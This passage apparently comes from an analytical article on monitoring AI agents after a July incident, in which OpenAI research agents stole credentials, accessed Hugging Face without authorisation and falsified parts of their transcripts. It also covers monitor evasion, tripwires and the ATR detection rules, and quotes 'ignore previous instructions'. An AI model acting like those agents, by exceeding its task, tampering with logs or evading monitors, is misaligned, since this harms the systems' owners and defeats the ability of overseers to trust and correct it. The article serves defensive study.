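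Network defenders have always worked without access to an intruder's thoughts. Hugging Face did too, and it noticed the attack before OpenAI, which had more evidence about the agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the company discovered the intrusion when several signals fitted together. It published that account on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led to its own investigation on 19 July and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

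Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs for analysis to closed models from commercial providers, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Bianco described this problem the following month. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, and did in hours what they say would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack, but says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

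People who write shared rules have the least evidence available to them. OpenAI let METR's team spend six days on its premises, but the 30 short passages of reasoning available to rule writers aren't enough to measure recall or false alarms. Hugging Face's timeline is more useful because it includes examples of the agents' commands. But these were chosen to explain an attack, so they aren't a fair sample of what a detector would have to sort through, which included long stretches of misleading output.

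Open rules for AI agents are at a disadvantage compared with ClamAV or YARA because their writers have few real logs to study. A malicious file is the same for everyone who receives it, so a volunteer can study a complete copy. A session log, however, records one company's agent at work and may contain passwords or customers' data. People who write Sigma rules face a similar shortage of real logs and partly make up for it by staging attacks on their own machines. Rule writers can stage prompt injections against agents in the same way, but it is much harder to stage an incident in which hundreds of agents from an unreleased model start cooperating.

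### When the agent itself misbehaves

Snort mostly protects a network from outsiders, but a monitor for AI agents may also have to protect people from the agent. In the July incident, no outsider had planted instructions for OpenAI's agents to find, so a detector that looks for hostile text from outside would have had little to detect at the start. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

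A model may also have read public detection rules in training, so a misbehaving agent might know what its monitor looks for.

Companies have long dealt with dishonest employees, including some who know how the monitoring works. They restrict what each person can access and watch for harmful actions regardless of motive. Much of this also applies to agents. For example, Quarry's rule for stolen credentials fires whether a prompt injection caused the theft or the agent was trying to cheat on a test.

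SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents can't easily distinguish them from real ones. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an alert is likely to be correct, although an agent on a broad but innocent search might come across one by accident. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. Anyone can publish the rule that an agent must not use a fake password, while each company keeps its own fake passwords secret and replaces them when necessary, much like cryptographic keys.

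A misbehaving agent may also interfere with the evidence. METR's team found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The changes were all small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each refers to. Human intruders alter logs too, and the usual defense is to keep a separate record that the intruder can't reach. For agents, that means recording commands on the system that runs them as well as in the session log.

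OpenAI checked whether the safeguards in its public products would have caught the July agents. One of them, a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests, would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so the classifier would presumably also have flagged agents that attacked only the targets they were given. It could have stopped the test, but that doesn't show that it can distinguish agents that misbehave from agents that follow instructions.

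Two of OpenAI's other results are more relevant. Models attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public coding product as with the simpler instructions used for research tests. A second model that reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tried. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI reports them without giving the number of harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped.

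Lin's funding appeal makes a much broader claim for ATR, predicting that agents that scheme or try to take control "will use exactly the attack patterns" that ATR is designed to catch. The appeal's test results, such as 97.1% recall on 666 samples from garak, don't measure this, because they concern material that people might use to attack or mislead an agent. No one seems to have published a test of ATR on the session logs of agents that misbehaved without an outside attacker, so Lin's prediction has no direct evidence behind it.

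The July incident gives the claim limited support. The agents stole credentials and gained unauthorised access, and ATR has rules for both. Messages from other agents also drew some of them away from their tasks, which is roughly what a prompt injection does. But in an example published by METR, one agent simply asks another to share details of its research, which a pattern such as "ignore previous instructions" would not match. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, so nobody had to trick them into thinking it was allowed. Some misaligned agents will probably do things that ATR can detect, but "exactly" is far too strong.

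OpenAI could test the claim without releasing its logs, because anyone can run ATR's public rules. It could run them on the transcripts of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and on those of agents that worked on the same tasks but stayed within their limits. The second group is essential because every agent was writing attack code, so the rules might flag all of them. If ATR flagged 80% of the attackers and 75% of the others, it would mostly be detecting work on attack code, which both groups did. If it flagged 80% and 1%, Lin would have good evidence that the rules can detect at least one kind of misbehaviour.
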